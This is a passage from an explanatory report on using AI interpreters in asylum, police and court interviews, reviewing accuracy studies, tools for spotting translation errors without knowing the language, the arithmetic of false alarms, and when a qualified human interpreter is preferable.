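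The difference between the app and the interpreters is too large to be due to sampling chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Each language had only 14 passages and apparently one interpreter. Different researchers coded the two sets of translations, although the same clinician judged both. The translators may have introduced some errors when they put the text back into English. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. For Burmese, they show eight clinically wrong passages but only four linguistically wrong ones, though the clinician was supposed to review only passages a researcher had already marked as wrong.

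*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for an AI interpreter, but the researchers were testing a tool built at their own institution, UTHealth Houston. Actors performed three scripted scenes from an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 33 lines in English and Spanish. LingualAI and two certified interpreters each translated the lines in both directions. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 without being told which were the AI's, though its synthetic voice may have revealed this.

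Before the test, the researchers decided to count the AI as no worse in practice if it scored no more than 0.30 points below the human interpreters. It met this standard for meaning (4.70 against 4.82), terminology and completeness. It failed on clarity, cultural appropriateness and every measure of delivery, with the largest gap in fluency (3.72 against 4.86). When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20 for two of the scenes, the AI passed only on terminology.

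An average difference of 0.12 points in meaning does not rule out critical errors by the AI. If raters gave a perfect score to 32 of 33 lines and the lowest score to the other, the average would also fall by about 0.12. Singh and colleagues mention mainly faults of delivery, such as misplaced pauses, which may well explain the lower average. A count of reversed or missing facts would have shown whether the AI made critical errors.

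LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to produce each translation, which would add about 48 minutes to an official interview of 300 turns. It also "refines" the transcript before translating it, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary. This may help a doctor, but in an asylum interview it risks replacing what the applicant said with what applicants usually say. The system is appealing because a ten-minute conversation costs about three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a telephone or video interpreter.

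A tool's accuracy in one language is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three tools on outpatient consultations. But the paper also cites research in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish, worse in Vietnamese and poorly in Russian.

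Results for written text can be an equally misleading guide to speech. The review *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 study of hospital discharge instructions in which ChatGPT and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences into Spanish and Chinese without an error that could affect the patient's understanding. Discharge instructions are in finished sentences, and the software does not have to work out what someone said before translating it.

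### Prepared and spontaneous speech

The kind of speech affects test results even within one language pair. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting simultaneously from English into Chinese. One source was a speech on AI that Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, read from a prepared text. The other was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Each source lasted about 15 minutes, and Ding split it in half.

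Two expert raters marked an error as major if it distorted, contradicted or left out a key message, and counted five minor errors as one major error, so lower scores were better. On the prepared speech, the best system scored 7.0 in both halves, beating 22 of the 26 people in the first half and 21 in the second. In the first half of the interview, the best system scored 14.4 and beat only three people, while the professionals averaged 7.9. In the second half, the best system beat ten people and did slightly better than the average student, but the professionals still did much better. Two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four texts.

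The human interpreters and the machines also made different kinds of errors. In the first half of the interview, the machines averaged 12.8 major errors of meaning, compared with 4.0 for the humans. The humans made more major omissions, averaging 3.1 compared with 0.8 for the machines. Ding suggests that interpreters under pressure drop details to preserve the main message, whereas the systems keep more of the words but get the meaning wrong more often.

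The human pattern is usually preferable for a conference audience, but an asylum officer may need the detail that an interpreter drops, so the comparison favours human interpreters less than it seems to. But interpreters omit things partly because they have to listen and speak at the same time, and official interviews mostly use the consecutive mode with short turns, which removes much of that pressure. It is less clear that this removes the machines' difficulty with meaning. Only 18% of the best system's major errors in the interview came from faulty speech recognition, compared with 80% in the prepared speech, so a clearer recording would have prevented few of the interview errors.

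The study is a preprint, Ding was one of the two raters, and each system interpreted each text only once. The scores also cover only the final text on the screen, not any confusion that earlier versions may have caused. Still, a supplier that demonstrates its product with a prepared speech may be showing it at its best.

### How often human interpreters err

On 12 April 2011, a woman in Portland, Oregon, had difficulty breathing. Her husband called the emergency line and gave their address in Spanish as 2601 111th Avenue. The interpreter told the operator 2600 101st Avenue, which sounded just as plausible, and the ambulance went there. The woman stopped breathing while she waited, and she died in hospital three days later after her family decided to withdraw life support.

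One call is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the trials give some idea of how often human interpreters make serious mistakes. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, human interpreters made clinically significant errors in 4.8% of passages, compared with 33.3% for the app. If errors were independent, a consultation with ten such passages would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one clinically significant error with a human interpreter, and about a 98% chance with the app.

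The human interpreters also varied in accuracy. The Amharic interpreter made clinically significant errors in three passages, compared with four for the app, and made more linguistic errors than the app did. Feinberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the local shortage of interpreters and the limits of their method. Where a language has few qualified interpreters, an authority cannot assume that whoever is available will do better than a machine.

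In Ding's study, interpreters with more training and experience had lower error scores. Advanced students averaged 11.8 and 15.7 in the two halves of the interview on a weighted count of major and minor errors, compared with 7.9 and 9.1 for professionals. The students had already passed a formal test of competence, so a bilingual relative or colleague with no training would probably do worse. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such untrained interpreters made clinically significant errors more often than professionals, but give no rate.

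Software can also introduce errors into human interpreting. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), some interpreters could see an automatic transcript while they worked. When the software omitted "oedema", swelling caused by fluid, the interpreter said "allergies". Interpreters without a transcript made mistakes too. One reduced a remark about the importance of managing stomach acidity to "Great, that's very important."

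These tests may exaggerate how often interpreters err in practice, because someone interpreting a recording cannot ask the speaker to repeat or explain anything. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) argues that even in a live conversation, current AI interpreters have no principled way to signal doubt, report that they misheard or ask for clarification, and calls this a safety problem in medical and legal settings.

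An AI interpreter should be compared with whatever else is available at the time. Court and colleagues observe that supporters of machine translation often compare it with no language help at all, although the law requires emergency services to provide language access and the proper standard is a qualified interpreter. An asylum authority schedules its interviews and can usually book a qualified interpreter. A police officer facing someone with a gun may have to choose between an AI interpreter now and a human one in three minutes. An error rate that would be unacceptable in an asylum interview may be tolerable in that situation.

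### From the clinic to the interview room

No published study appears to report an error rate for an AI interpreter in real asylum or police interviews. The health care trials can suggest what to expect, but several differences limit how far their figures apply to these interviews.

The most important limitation is that Feinberg and colleagues tested only what doctors said to patients. An asylum decision depends mainly on what the applicant says, and the applicant may be frightened, speak a regional dialect and have no experience of talking to a machine. Singh and colleagues tested speech in both directions, but with scripted lines in English and Spanish, two of the languages for which developers have the most data.

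Feinberg and colleagues tested languages closer to those of asylum applicants. When Google Translate translated into Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, 42.9% of passages were clinically wrong, three times the 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese. That gap probably carries over to asylum interviews, since it fits what is known about how developers train these systems. The exact percentages may not, because a newer or more specialised system could do considerably better than Google Translate. They also don't show how any system would handle Dari or Tigrinya.

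Doctors explain a limited range of conditions and treatments in familiar terms, while an asylum applicant may describe a village, a militia and a sequence of events that no training text contains. Clinicians and caseworkers also differ on what makes an error serious. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, "swelling" in place of "cyst" did not count as clinically significant because the two are similar enough for a patient's purposes. An officer comparing two accounts of an injury might treat the same substitution as a contradiction.

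Turn length has the opposite effect, because longer passages leave more room for error and the 78.5-word passages are much longer than the one or two sentences that EUAA recommends for asylum interviews. If each passage were split into four turns and errors were independent, the app's error rate would fall from one in three passages to about one in ten turns, and the interpreters' rate would fall to about one in 80 turns. A 300-turn interview would then contain about 29 serious errors with the app and four with the interpreters. This is only an illustration, but both rates are far above 0.1%, and even at 0.1% an interview of that length has a 26% chance of containing a critical error.

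Police forces may soon have the recordings needed for a better estimate. Stockton's cameras store the original speech with the translation, so bilingual scorers could compare the two for a sample of encounters in each language. The results would cover roadside stops, which are shorter and simpler than formal interviews, but they would come from real conversations between officers and the public.

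## Tools for detecting errors without knowing the language

Testing can show an authority how often an AI interpreter makes critical errors, but an officer needs to know during an interview whether the sentence on the screen contains one. Developers have built several aids for people who have to judge a translation but know only one of its languages. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting adequate translations and rejecting the rest. An aid can fail by reassuring officers too easily or by making them doubt so much that they cannot hold an interview.

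### How five aids work

Suppose an officer who knows no Dari tells an applicant in English, "You do not have to answer this today." The AI interpreter translates this into Dari as "You must not answer this today," which forbids an answer instead of making it optional.

With back-translation, software translates the Dari back into English, and the officer compares the result with what she said. If the screen shows "You must not answer this today", she can see the problem at once. Anyone with a translation app can do this by swapping the two languages.

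Quality estimation scores a rendition against the original, without needing a correct translation for comparison. Some versions of COMET work this way. Raw scores mean little to most people, so designers often convert them into labels. The officer might see "retains most of the meaning", which could arguably be accurate even when the part that was lost matters to the applicant's case.

Error highlights mark the words that a model predicts are wrong, sometimes with colours for severity. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that lists each suspect phrase with its severity and type of error. The model also outputs the surrounding words so that software can locate the phrase in the text. In the example, the officer would see that a Dari verb had been flagged as wrong, but would not know what it meant.

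A language model can compare the original with the translation and comment on the translation in writing, in the user's language. For example, it might write that the English made an answer optional but the Dari forbids one. Of these tools, this one helps the user most directly when the model is right, but a wrong explanation can be just as clear as a correct one.

Question-and-answer tables take the most steps. A language model splits the original into separate facts and writes questions about them. Software back-translates the rendition, and the model answers each question once from the original and once from the back-translation. The table shows the answers side by side, with colours for matches and mismatches. A poorly chosen question can miss an error. If "do not have to answer today" became "must not answer today", the question "What did the officer say about answering today?" would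 reveal the mismatch, but "Does the applicant have to answer today?" would produce "No" both times.

### How back-translation misleads

A back-translation is the product of two translations, and the officer sees only the result of the second. If the officer says "You do not have to answer this today" and the Dari translation wrongly tells the applicant not to answer, the back-translation may still match the officer's words exactly, because officers say this far more often than they forbid people to answer.

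The return translation can also introduce an error. Dari does not distinguish "he" from "she", so the officer's "She reported it" may come back as "He reported it", and the officer will start correcting a Dari translation that was right.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) note in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* that researchers have long criticised back-translation on both grounds. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that the second translation will reverse an error and so hide it, but does not rule this out, because the two systems may share much of their training text. Question-and-answer tables have the same weakness, since one of their two columns comes from a back-translation.

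### Two studies with written text

Mehandru and colleagues tested two of these aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first did this without help, then 35 repeated the task with back-translations and 30 with labels based on a quality estimation score. Bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

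The labels helped more than back-translation overall. On a measure that rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises confidence in wrong ones, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels. With back-translation it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a change that could easily have been chance.

Physicians caught dangerous errors much more often with back-translations than with labels. The bilingual physicians had rated one translation, of instructions for taking two antibiotics, as highly risky. It was rejected by 94% of the physicians with back-translations and 53% of those with labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. This was partly because the labels were often too favorable. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk of harm, the quality estimation model rated two as consistent with the original and five as keeping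 most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label.

The physicians given back-translations were worse than the others at judging adequate translations, so they may have caught more errors partly because they were more willing to reject any translation. That bias would be reasonable when the alternative is a short wait for a translator. It would do more harm in an interview, where every rejection interrupts someone's account.

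*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids: highlights, explanations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 information with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Participants answered first without help and then with one randomly assigned aid. Five bilingual annotators had supplied the correct answers, and half of the translations were safe to share.

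| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations accepted, after | Bad translations rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every aid except highlights produced a statistically significant improvement, though the gain from highlights (5.4 percentage points) was close to the gain from explanations (5.9). The group using question-and-answer tables made the most correct decisions, but it had also started highest. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain than the tables (11.3 points against 10.6), and the two groups' final results did not differ significantly. Since a question-and-answer table also requires a back-translation, there is little evidence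 that the extra steps are worthwhile.

Participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. Without help, they accepted 73.3% of the good translations but rejected only 50.9% of the bad ones, about the rate expected by chance. Even with question-and-answer tables, they would have shared almost a third of the bad translations. With explanations, they judged both kinds about equally well, but they accepted fewer good translations than participants overall had accepted without help.

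Highlights appeared on the Spanish text, which the participants could not read. One participant called them "useless" because they did not show what the marked words meant. Participants who used highlights also reported the highest mental burden, 4.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4 for the other aids. Explanations and question-and-answer tables were rated equally helpful (4.39 out of 5), but explanations improved decisions by only about half as much. An authority that chose an aid by asking staff which one they liked could easily choose a less effective one.

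The two studies disagree about whether back-translation improves decisions overall, possibly because they produced the original translations differently. Ki and colleagues used human translations with planted errors, such as an altered word or a missing phrase, and used Google Translate only for the back-translations. In the physicians' study, Google Translate translated in both directions, which is closer to how most people use back-translation and gives errors more chance to cancel out.

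### Tests that begin with speech

Both studies began with accurate written text, whereas interviews are spoken. Three more recent studies come closer to working from speech.

In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), people recorded short requests in English, such as a question for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered up to ten questions about each translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation. The English speakers rated the translation's usability twice, first with only a Portuguese text they couldn't read, and again after learning the checker's marks and score. The researchers collected 1,738 sets of ratings from 174 speakers.

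Speakers gave lower ratings on average once they had this information. The average fell from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5 among white American speakers, and it fell most among native Hindi speakers, from 3.76 to 3.35. The checkers had scored the native Hindi speakers' translations lowest, but before seeing the results, these speakers had rated their translations slightly higher than Black American speakers had rated theirs. So they did not realise that the systems served them worst until someone tested what the other side had understood.

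The share of questions that the Portuguese speakers answered correctly correlated with the final ratings more strongly than any other measure, at 0.63. The correlation was 0.56 for the checker's overall score and 0.42 to 0.49 for the automatic metrics. The difference was greatest among the best third of translations, where an overall score is a poor guide to whether a particular date or quantity was translated correctly.

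This supports the idea behind question-and-answer tables, but it doesn't show that an automatic version would work in an interview. People answered the questions, and a bilingual person marked their answers. The researchers prepared the requests in advance using existing dialogues and language models, favoured those with many checkable facts, and had people read them aloud in quiet surroundings. During an interview, software would have to write questions about each new answer from its own transcript.

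*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the listener's position. In it, 45 people were given 16 short passages of French audio with Whisper's English translation. They chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation, and a language model then tried to answer a comprehension question from the resulting text. Eleven passages contained an error that would make the model answer wrongly. Participants gained points for a right answer but lost some for every retranslation they requested.

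One group had no aid, one had a French transcript and one had highlighted errors in the English. The model answered correctly 64.6% of the time for the group with no aid, 68.0% with transcripts and 70.0% with highlights. But people with highlights tended to send any marked text for retranslation, and they averaged 38.5 points, compared with 46.9 for people without an aid. An officer who did the same in an interview would stop to query every highlighted word.

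Participants with only basic French hardly improved with practice. They learned to request more retranslations but not to choose them better, and transcripts did not help them. Most aids were tested with only four or five people at each level of French, so these differences are only suggestive. Still, an officer who knows no Dari has less information for spotting errors than a beginner in French. Participants learned most readily from sentences that were incomplete or unnatural, or that the system had apparently misheard. A fluent critical error, such as "did not" for "could not", would not look incomplete or unnatural.

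The highlights in this study were also better than any an officer could get, because Han and colleagues produced them by comparing Whisper's output with a correct English version, which is not available in a live interview.

The third study, *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025), recorded online meetings between people who used different languages and relied on live machine translation. In two of the meetings, staff from an integration centre acted out an interview between an officer and a refugee. Two annotators examined 14 meetings and marked 222 misunderstandings, counting each annotator's separately. They attributed 36.5% to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults or causes that would also arise in a shared language. In about 43% of cases, the speakers showed no sign of having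 noticed the misunderstanding.

The researchers then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google language model, to find the misunderstandings in English transcripts of the meetings. They report that it found 77% of them and that 47% of its warnings were correct, but their table of results implies the reverse. The table lists 122 correct warnings, 36 false ones and 137 missed misunderstandings. On those counts, Gemini found 47% of the misunderstandings, and 77% of its warnings were correct. A newer model would probably do better, but Gemini received whole conversations after they had ended, with translations that people had revised, and a live detector would have neither.

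### Who can use each aid

Participants in the two text studies understood the original but could not read the translation. An officer is in the same position when asking a question, but when the applicant answers, the officer understands only the translation.

| Aid | Can the speaker use it? | Can the listener use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Yes, by comparing it with what they said | No, because it is in the language they do not know |
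| Quality score | Yes, but it does not identify the error | Yes, with the same limit |
| Highlights | Barely, because the marked words are in the other language | Partly: they can read the marked words but do not know the right ones |
| Written explanation | Yes, if it is in their language | Yes, if it is in theirs, but they cannot check it |
| Question-and-answer table | Yes | Only in a modified form that nobody has tested on listeners |

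Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit someone who reads only the translation, and leave a study of such readers to future work. For question-and-answer tables, they suggest drawing the answers from two versions in the reader's language. In an interview, a second system could translate the applicant's Dari into English, and software could compare the answers drawn from the two English versions. A mismatch would show that the translations differed, but the officer would not know which one to believe.

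The aids with the best results therefore help the officer mainly with her own questions. This is useful because a distorted question can make an accurate answer misleading. But the decision rests largely on the applicant's answers, and the applicant is the only person in the room who could check those by back-translation.

Tools that check one turn at a time, such as automatic metrics, would rate an accurately translated "No" as correct even if the interpreter had changed the question. A question-and-answer table for the officer's question might reveal the change, but only if it included a question about the altered detail.

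Finally, the participants in these studies could send a doubtful translation elsewhere, mostly to a bilingual reviewer or a professional translator. An officer without a human interpreter on call can only ask again through the same AI interpreter. Some of Čechovič and colleagues' participants complained that the system badly mistranslated talk about the conversation itself, such as a question about who should speak first. A clarifying question like "Did you mean that you were unable to go?" is similar, so it may be mistranslated too.

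### When the checker shares the interpreter's faults

A detector is most useful when it fails on different sentences from the AI interpreter, but many fail on the same ones because they start from the same transcript. In the earlier example of the Afghan woman's uncle, the speech recogniser dropped the *na* that made her sentence negative. A quality estimation model comparing the Persian for "was at home" with the English "was at home" should give the translation a high score. An explanation or a question-and-answer table would not reveal the error either.

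Back-translation can avoid this problem if the woman reads or hears the result, because she compares it with what she meant rather than with the transcript. It has to start from the output the officer received, including any synthetic voice, because a back-translation of the text alone would miss a mispronounced name.

In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a leading text-based quality estimation model performs when it relies on automatic transcripts. The model ranked translations of academic talks, and they compared its rankings with those of human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It scored 0.33 for German and 0.36 for Chinese with a human transcript, but 0.28 and 0.29 with a transcript from Whisper. Even the higher scores are modest for a tool meant to judge individual sentences.

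Some detectors work from the audio instead of a transcript. *SpeechQE* (2024) was an early attempt, for translation systems that produce no transcript. *HydraQE* (2026) describes a newer model that outperformed both transcript-based checkers and earlier audio-based ones. Its developers trained it partly on translations they had deliberately corrupted, a sensible way to supply examples of errors that good systems rarely make. Neither paper shows how many critical errors such a model would catch in an interview.

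A model with access to the audio may not use it. Züfle and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of translations in which only the speaker's voice, for example through stress or a pause, showed which one was right. Neither text-based nor audio-based detectors could reliably choose the right one. The researchers found that this was partly because models tended to ignore the source speech and judge the translation alone. A checker that does this will favour sentences that read well, as the officer is already likely to do.

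### The arithmetic of false alarms

Critical errors are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI interpreter makes critical errors in 6 of an interview's 300 turns, and the detector catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the other turns. It would flag about 34 turns, of which about 4 would contain critical errors.

The detector catches 70% of the 6 critical errors, or about 4, and misses about 2. It also flags 10% of the other 294 turns, which adds about 29 false alarms. The officer sees about 34 warnings, roughly one every nine turns, and only one in eight is real. If the detector's chances of catching each error are independent, it catches all six in about 12% of such interviews (0.7^6). In the other 88% or so, at least one critical error passes without a warning.

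The results depend heavily on the error rate and the false alarm rate:

| Critical errors in 300 turns | Correct turns wrongly flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 29.4 | 13% |
| 6 | 1% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30.0 | 0.7% |

The last row is an average for an AI interpreter that makes a critical error in 0.1% of turns. An officer using it would see about 140 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start ignoring them long before the real one came. A better interpreter needs a more precise detector because its errors are rarer. For the same reason, Gemini's share of correct warnings, whether 47% or 77%, would not carry over to interviews. The annotators in that test found about nine misunderstandings in a typical meeting, counting delays and technical faults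 as well as translation errors.

Developers can trade missed errors against false alarms by changing when the detector issues a warning. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) gives its instructions for detecting critical errors with language models in written translation from English to German. They cover reversed negation, wrong numbers and dates, mistranslated names, safety risks and offensive language. One set also includes changes in the strength of a modal verb, which would cover "could not" becoming "did not". Another set includes the line "If uncertain, choose NOT," meaning the model should report no error. This reduces false alarms in routine text, but an asylum authority might prefer the opposite instruction for dates and negations.

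An authority can also limit the detector to a few kinds of turn, such as those that contain a date or a negation. If 60 of the 300 turns qualify and they include all 6 errors, the same detector still catches about 4 of the errors but raises only about 5 false alarms. But it gives no warning about errors in other turns.

### False reassurance

Most turns in an interview would carry no warning. In the example with 6 errors, about 266 turns would go unflagged, and about 2 of them would contain a critical error. The risk in an unflagged turn is therefore about 0.7%, down from 2%, but officers can easily mistake the absence of a warning for a guarantee. In Ki and colleagues' study, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors" when the highlighting model found nothing, which an officer could reasonably read as meaning that there were none.

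In the same study, the aids sometimes led people to drop a correct suspicion. Across the four groups, participants had rightly rejected a bad translation 367 times before they saw the aid. In 61 of those cases, or about one in six, they then accepted it. The aids also led them to reject 150 of the 352 bad translations they had first accepted, so the overall effect was still good. But an interview contains far fewer bad translations than the study did, and an average benefit matters little to the person whose claim is at stake.

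Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zouhar and others in which people used machine translation to book hotel rooms. Back-translation made them much more confident in the translations but did not improve the translations. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who did not know both languages relied too much on poor translations because they had no other way to proceed, not because they trusted them, so low confidence is not a reliable safeguard. Experiencing the effects of errors during the study made them reconsider how much to rely on such translations in future. Training for officers could therefore include interviews with planted errors that the trainer reveals afterwards.

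A warning can also do harm if the officer misreads it. An orange mark beside an answer is meant to show that the translation is doubtful, but an officer assessing credibility may doubt the answer instead. The display should therefore make clear that the warning is about the interpreter, and the applicant should hear about any warning the officer acts on.

### The burden on the interviewee

Only the speaker can use back-translation, so checking an applicant's account this way gives the applicant more work. After each answer, they would have to read or hear a machine's version of what they had just said, compare it with their memory and object if something was wrong. Ki and colleagues' participants rated the mental burden of this task at about 4 out of 7. Those participants were calm and literate, and typically needed 15 minutes to judge 20 sentences on a subject that didn't concern them personally.

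An applicant describing torture would have to check each repeated sentence between painful answers, perhaps for hours. Hearing a synthetic voice repeat the account could itself be distressing. Some people would stop listening closely and agree to everything. Others might be afraid to contradict a government machine, or might think the repetition meant that the officer did not believe them. If the system then treated their silence or tired "yes" as confirmation, the record would look more reliable than it was.

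A written back-translation or question-and-answer table is useless to someone who cannot read, and so is a coloured label unless somebody explains it. Software can read a back-translation aloud, but a table of paired answers is much harder to follow by ear. Reading aloud also requires a good synthetic voice, which some languages lack, including some in which the AI interpreter is likely to make the most errors.

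The checks also take time. Machine translation alone slowed Čechovič and colleagues' meetings, where participants typically felt that the conversation took about twice as long as usual. Most noticed no extra tiredness, but a few felt up to three times as tired. Ki and colleagues report that generating question-and-answer tables took 3 minutes 48 seconds on eight graphics processors. If that covers all 20 texts, each table took about 11 seconds, and waiting for one after every turn would add nearly an hour to a 300-turn interview. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but not the time people need to read the tables.

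It makes more sense to divide the checking according to who can do it. The officer can check back-translations of her own questions, particularly those with a negation or a legal term, and reword any that come back with a different meaning. Software can check the applicant's answers for a few types of error. It is best to ask the applicant to confirm only the few facts likely to decide the case, which the officer can read back. Bilingual reviewers can check the rest from the recording.

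## When to use an AI interpreter and how to run the interview

Back-translation, read-back and later review make an AI interpreter less risky, but they take time and still miss some errors. An officer should therefore first check what other options are available, and use an AI interpreter only if none of them is better.

### The alternatives to an AI interpreter

A qualified interpreter who is available now is a better choice than AI for anything that could affect a decision. The choice is harder when a qualified interpreter is only available later, when the only person available is an untrained bilingual, or when nobody is available.

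Whether to wait for a human interpreter depends on how urgent the conversation is. Officials may conclude too soon that none exists. CEPEJ's *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), adopted by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, describe a court in Vienna that cannot find a Somali interpreter in time and appoints one in Berlin to work remotely. For a defendant who speaks only Kyrgyz, they suggest relay interpreting, in which one interpreter translates into Russian and another from Russian into German. CEPEJ calls this a last resort because each extra step can add errors, but a court can still ask either interpreter what a word meant.

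Untrained bilinguals often act as interpreters. CRLA (2026), a Californian legal aid organisation, quotes an instruction on a county court's website to bring your own interpreter to its self-help centre. In Napa County, court staff sometimes suggest using a relative or friend, and a temporary judge recently proposed that a lawyer interpret for their own client. Even ATA, which wants professional interpreters for any encounter that carries risk, accepts that AI has a place when the alternative is a volunteer or another non-professional.

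An AI interpreter has no stake in the case, unlike a husband who interprets for a wife reporting violence. But an untrained bilingual may know a dialect the software lacks, and can notice when a question makes no sense. No trial appears to have compared AI with untrained interpreters in official interviews, so the choice is a matter of judgement. A well-tested AI system is probably better than a relative with an interest in the outcome, but probably worse than a neutral stranger who speaks a dialect the system doesn't support. In CEPEJ's example, a court uses a community member to interpret Tigré in an urgent hearing. The court checks that the person is independent, explains the limits of the role, keeps the turns short and records the hearing if the law allows.

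An AI interpreter is better than no interpreter when the conversation has to happen now and the officer treats the answers as provisional. The risk is that a bad AI rendition can leave both people satisfied and put a false statement on file, whereas with no interpreter they know that they have failed to communicate and the officer writes nothing down. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidance on AI in interpreting, presents a survey in which 36% of 2,256 responses agreed that a machine is better than no interpreter and another 8% strongly agreed.

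### The arguments for and against

Supporters of AI interpreting point first to urgency. Nunes Vieira's *Critical Language Barriers* quotes a supervisor of emergency call handlers who used machine translation to tell a caller that the centre was trying to connect an interpreter. The caller would otherwise have heard an unexplained silence. Professionals already use such tools without waiting for an official system. In his 2024 survey, 58% of those who had used machine translation at work did so on personal devices.

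Supporters also argue that AI interpreters can help when a language has few interpreters or when interviewees fear an interpreter from their own community. CEPEJ warns that in a small language community, social ties and worries about confidentiality can undermine trust in the proceedings. A woman describing rape may reasonably fear that the interpreter knows her family. With an AI interpreter, nobody from her community has to hear her account.

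Opponents reply that an official interview is the wrong place for a tool that guesses. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the US National Center for State Courts, advises courts never to use machine translation for court events, legal information or long and complex exchanges. Spulak reasons that even at a 6% error rate, the errors may include the date of a hearing, and someone who misses a hearing can be arrested or lose the case by default. ATA stresses that interpreters also manage the conversation, report unclear speech and correct themselves. Another worry is that a stopgap will become permanent, because managers who see interviews go ahead without interpreters have less reason to pay for them.

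ATA's 2024 statement favoring professional interpreters is an opinion, not the result of a trial, and ATA's members compete with AI. But its position is consistent with the results of Feinberg and colleagues. Urgency is the strongest argument for using AI. The shortage of interpreters is a weaker argument than it looks, because a language with few interpreters often has little recorded speech for training a system. Fear of the interpreter is a serious reason to change interpreters, but one in another country who works by telephone and doesn't hear the interviewee's name may ease that fear. If the interviewee still refuses a human interpreter, they may give a fuller account through an AI interpreter, although it also sends that account to a supplier's computers.

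### Stakes, reliance and drift

Nunes Vieira sorts uses of machine translation by how high the stakes are and how far people rely on the tool instead of gestures, a partly shared language or a human interpreter. Uses with high stakes and high reliance are the most worrying, but low reliance does not make a high-stakes conversation safe. For example, an officer who distrusts a human interpreter and checks each sentence with an app may replace a correct version with a wrong one.

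He also warns that small talk can turn into a conversation about important matters. A paediatrician in his survey described parents who came back with more questions after the telephone interpreter had gone and typed them into Google Translate. The answer was usually a yes, a no or a number, so calling the interpreter back seemed excessive, even though the number could be a dose. Spulak gives courts the same warning and recommends training staff to recognise when this happens.

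| Situation | Stakes | Reliance on the AI interpreter | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions at a front desk | Usually low | Moderate, since signs and maps help | AI interpreter |
| Roadside stop | Can rise within seconds | High until an interpreter joins | AI for immediate safety, then a telephone interpreter |
| Suspect's interview under caution | High | Almost total | Qualified interpreter |
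| Full asylum interview | High | Almost total | Qualified interpreter, remote or by relay if necessary |

A front-desk clerk can use an AI interpreter to tell someone where the toilets are. Spulak is more cautious about directions to a particular courtroom or filing counter, since a mistake could make someone miss a hearing or a deadline. The clerk can write down the room number and mark it on a map. If the visitor asks whether a deadline has passed, or starts to explain why they fled, the clerk should stop and call a human interpreter.

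At a roadside stop, an officer can use an AI interpreter to ask urgent questions, such as whether anyone is hurt or whether a child is in the car, and to explain that a human interpreter is on the way. The officer should wait for the human interpreter before asking for consent to a search or an account of what happened, unless waiting would put someone in danger. Sensible answers to the first questions are not a reason to carry on without one, because "Are you hurt?" is much easier to translate than an explanation of who was driving and why.

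Police should interview suspects through a qualified human interpreter. The interview begins with a caution, which in England and Wales tells suspects that they need not say anything, but that staying silent about something they later rely on in court may harm their defence. The caution contains a negation, a condition and a reference to a future trial, and a suspect who misunderstands it may speak or stay silent for the wrong reason. While waiting for the interpreter, police can hand over a professionally translated notice of rights and use the AI interpreter for questions about food or medicine. If a life depends on an immediate answer, such as where a missing child is, the officer can ask that one question through the AI and ask it again later through the human interpreter.

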